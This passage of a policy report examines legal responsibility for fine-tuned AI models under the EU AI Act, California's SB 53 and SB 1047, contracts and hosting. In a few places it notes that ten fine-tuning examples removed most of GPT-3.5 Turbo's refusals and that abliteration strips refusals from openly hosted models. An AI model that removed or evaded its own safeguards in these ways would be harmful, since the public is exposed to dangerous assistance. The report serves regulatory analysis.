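|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, self-serve training | Provider and customer | Provider and customer | Provider and customer |
| Closed model, managed contract | Provider and customer | Provider and customer | Provider and customer |
| Open-weight model on a rented host | Host and customer | Host (on its own servers) and customer | Host and customer |
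| Open-weight model on the customer's machines | Customer | Customer | Customer |

In the last two rows, the original developer can't see or stop the altered model, and it may earn nothing from it.

Testing costs less when one provider does it for all its customers. Suppose 1,000 customers fine-tune models through the same service. If the provider spends $50,000 on a refusal test and $20 on each run, the total is $70,000. If every customer spends $5,000 on its own test, the total is $5 million. But the provider's test may detect lost refusals and still miss wrong advice about a customer's own products, which only the customer knows well enough to check.

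### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, broadly whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the company that did the fine-tuning becomes the new model's provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer that question. A downstream developer becomes the provider only if its modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The main indication of such a change is

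C_modification > ⅓ · C_original

where C is the training compute, measured in arithmetic operations.

If a downstream developer can't know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ operations if the starting model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Systemic risk means a risk of serious, large-scale harm from the most capable models, and the Act presumes it above 10²⁵ operations. The Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose above 10²³ operations.

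The rule does not seem to have changed in 2026. In April, a European Commission Q&A still gave both the one-third rule and the substitute figures. The Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the Act, took effect in July, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concern this rule. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

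A downstream developer that becomes a provider has duties only for its own modification. It must document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If the starting model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model does too. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

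It is less clear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's service. According to a footnote in the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor. The customer chooses the training data, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights, so the Commission could treat the provider as the modifier. The fine-tuned version would then probably count as part of the provider's model, and the provider's existing duties would cover it.

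The guidelines also don't specify who must keep the documents accurate when a modification stays below the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the duty stays with the original provider, unless the downstream developer puts its own name or trademark on the modified model. The original provider would then be responsible for describing a change it may not know about.

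### Comparing a typical job with the threshold

Training takes about six operations per weight for every token. Suppose a recruitment company trains a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, or roughly 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. The job uses

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

LoRA would use somewhat less, because it doesn't compute updates for the frozen weights. The table compares the full figure with the threshold in three situations. The first assumes the developer originally trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

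| What the company knows about the starting model | Threshold (operations) | Threshold ÷ the company's job |
|---|---|---|
| It used 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 500,000 |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 800,000 |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | about 8,000 |

If the company updates all the weights, the size of the model cancels out, so the company crosses the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. In this example, a third is 5 trillion tokens. The Commission made the threshold relative so that large and small models would be treated alike. If the model doesn't pose a systemic risk and the company can't estimate its original compute, the threshold is much lower, but the company in this example would still need to train on about 79 billion tokens.

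The amount of compute used in a modification is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. In the 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Training the 70-billion-weight model on ten 500-token examples for five passes takes about 10¹⁶ operations, some 300 million times less than the threshold in the second row, and abliteration requires no training on examples.

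The general test could still cover such a case, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and a model without refusals may well present a different systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed that threshold. A company relying on that answer would reasonably conclude that removing a model's refusals with a small dataset gave it no provider duties.

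There are still good reasons to keep a compute threshold. A company can calculate its compute before training, from the number of weights and tokens. A threshold based on lost refusals would require every company to run a safety test to find out whether the law applied, and regulators would have to choose the test requests, the judge and the cut-off. Chance would decide many cases near the cut-off, because the random seed alone can shift the harmful compliance rate by several points.

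Compute is also a reasonable guide to whether a company should publish more about its training data, since a very large training run usually needs a lot of new data. But the guidelines use the same figure to decide who should assess the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it is a poor guide to that. A separate duty for anyone who deliberately removes a capable model's safeguards and then distributes the model would address this problem more directly. The duty would not apply to companies that fine-tune support bots, though regulators would struggle to enforce it against people who publish anonymously.

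The Commission expects few downstream developers to cross the threshold now, but more to cross it as they use more compute. Reinforcement learning could push more of them over, because it requires generating many answers for each update. For models with systemic risk, the guidelines require developers to count the compute used to generate private training data, including data they discard. A company that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute used for all 100.

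### When the use is high-risk

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems (models combined with the software that people use), and under them a downstream developer's duties depend on what the system is for. The recruitment company's fine-tuning is far below the compute threshold. But according to the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, as summarised by Mayer Brown, a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions.

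Article 25 can transfer the duties of a system's original provider to another company, for example when that company substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The company must then manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs and make sure people can oversee it. Before putting the system on the market, the company must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. The European Commission says a later substantial modification may require a new assessment.

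The company's sales material and instructions also help determine its system's purpose. Under the draft guidance, if a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, regulators will treat those uses as part of its purpose. A company that fine-tunes an office assistant and doesn't intend it for choosing between job applicants should therefore say so clearly.

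The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Systems already in service by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The recruitment company could therefore face the full requirements if it retrains its model in 2028 and the retraining counts as such a change. It isn't obvious that a routine update with new examples would count.

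Many fine-tuned models will fall outside both sets of rules. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. A customer-service bot must normally tell people they are talking to an AI, but if it isn't high-risk, the Act doesn't require anyone to retest its refusals after fine-tuning.

The Omnibus also added a ban that applies to systems because of what they can produce, regardless of how much training went into them. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell systems in the EU that lack reasonable measures to prevent the creation of child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to images, video and audio, so it doesn't cover text-only models that give instructions for crimes. But it shows that lawmakers can require safeguards against particular harms without setting a compute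 threshold.

### California and Congress

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes operations used for the original training and for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into smaller runs.

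The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the law as applying to a developer that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. That wording leaves it unclear whether a company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model has trained one. The finished model is above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the recruitment company's fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would have added only about 0.000004% of that number. If the law did cover such a company, most of the law's duties would apply only if the company and its affiliates had annual revenue above $500 million.

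SB 53 requires reporting but doesn't make frontier developers liable for downstream harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Someone harmed by a fine-tuned model would therefore have to rely on other laws.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, addressed fine-tuning more directly, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. For a starting model at the bill's 10²⁶ threshold, that is 30% of the original compute, close to the share the EU chose a year later. Both thresholds would cover another large developer that continued training the model on a huge scale, but not someone who removed its refusals.

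Members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of abliterated models in late April 2026, according to WXXI News. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that people could use such models to build weapons of mass destruction. The models are openly available on Hugging Face, a mainstream public site, though Ogles described them as available on a kind of black market. A law aimed at these models would need to address open distribution by individuals, because rules for companies with $500 million in revenue don't apply to them.

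### What contracts and licences can do

The provider of a closed model can use its contract to get information that the law doesn't require customers to supply. Under the AI Act, providers must keep their documentation up to date, and the official templates ask about fine-tuned versions. The Act doesn't require downstream developers to send that information back to the provider. Orrick therefore advises providers to write several terms into their contracts:

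- The customer reports its modifications promptly and supplies the documents the provider needs.
- The provider may audit the customer and limit the kinds of fine-tuning it does.
- The customer pays for updates to the provider's regulatory documents.
- The customer reimburses any fine that its own breach causes the provider to pay.
- A customer that releases the model under its own name becomes its provider.

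These terms favour the original provider, and a small customer may have little power to change them. But they protect the provider less than they appear to. If a regulator fines the provider €15 million because of a customer's breach, and the customer has only €1 million, the provider will recover at most €1 million. The contract also can't take away the rights of an injured person who never signed it.

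The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build systems on someone else's model report suspected breaches of the original provider's duties, such as failing to supply the required documentation. This helps with missing information, but it doesn't settle who pays if a fine-tuned model harms someone in the meantime.

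Open-weight licences usually leave more of the risk with the downstream developer. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 provide the work "as is" and exclude most liability as far as the law allows. If a company fine-tunes such a model and it stops refusing harmful requests, the company will rarely have a contractual claim against the original developer.

The AI Act also exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from some duties, including giving detailed documentation to companies that build on them. The developer must still publish the weights and basic information about the model's abilities and limits. Companies that fine-tune these models on their own machines may therefore know less about the starting model than a closed provider's customers do, and nobody else tests the fine-tuned model.

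The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The audit and reporting terms that Orrick recommends for closed models could also put the exemption at risk. The European Commission does accept proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms may influence a company that cares about its legal position, but the developer can't see what people do with a downloaded model, so it will seldom know when someone has broken the licence.

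### What hosts can remove

Hosts such as Hugging Face can limit access to models made for harmful purposes. But Hugging Face has left thousands of abliterated models online, so it evidently doesn't remove models merely for no longer refusing requests. The EU guidelines support a limited role for hosts. When an organisation uploads a general-purpose model it developed to another organisation's site, the developer is the provider, not the site.

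The case for giving hosts more responsibility is that a single site can act on many models at once. Regulators could require hosts to remove models advertised for fraud or child abuse, or to verify who uploads the most capable altered models. This would make casual access harder, but copies can survive on other sites after the originals have gone, as happened when one prolific uploader disappeared. According to the NPR report published by WXXI News, the creator of the main abliteration tool is working to keep it available in case sites start removing altered models.

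Hosts would also have to judge what a model is for, which is difficult when a security researcher and a criminal may want the same one. A site that faced large fines for every mistake would probably remove many lawful models. Duties on hosts are easier to justify for models with an openly harmful purpose or models that a regulator has specifically identified as dangerous.

### The original developer, the modifier or the deployer

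Regulating original developers is attractive because they are few, have more money, know their models best, and can act before thousands of others build on a model. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require original developers to add safeguards and restrict some modifications. For a closed model, this could mean blocking fine-tuned versions that fail a safety test. For an open-weight model, it could mean running a worst-case test before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

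Such rules can't cover every later change, and they might leave a regulator unable to act against the person who made a dangerous change. In response, developers might also forbid useful modifications or close their fine-tuning services, as OpenAI is doing for other reasons.

The argument for regulating the modifier is that it chose the training data, knows what the model is for, and can compare the model's behaviour before and after training. For example, the modifier may be the only one who knows that its training file contains years of careless medical advice. Williams and colleagues consider requiring some downstream developers to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents, but warn that these developers are numerous, diverse and often small. It would make no sense to require a biological risk assessment from a shop that fine-tunes a model on its returns policy, but a short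 test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests would take the shop little effort.

Others would leave responsibility with the deployer, the company that puts the model to use. The deployer decides who can use the system, writes its instructions and profits from it. A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's bad advice doesn't care whether the cause was fine-tuning, a poor prompt or the starting model. Courts can deal with many such cases without a special rule for fine-tuning. One of the options Williams and colleagues list for policymakers is to clarify how existing liability law applies.

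This works less well when the deployer bought a finished model and knew little about how the seller trained it. Liability also usually comes after the harm, and a small company can't compensate the victims of a major attack. The parties may need test results for both the starting model and the fine-tuned one to show where a fault came from. A downstream developer that kept these results could more easily defend itself or make a claim against its supplier.

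Williams and colleagues recommend combining rules for original developers, which they expect to be necessary, with voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers. They would add duties for downstream developers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This is more convincing than placing all responsibility on one party, because control passes from one company to another as a model moves from its developer to its users. Their proposal also differs from the EU's approach in whom it would regulate. Someone who used ten examples to remove the refusals of a highly capable open model would be far below the EU's compute threshold, but could be the kind of developer that Williams and colleagues think regulators should be ready to cover.
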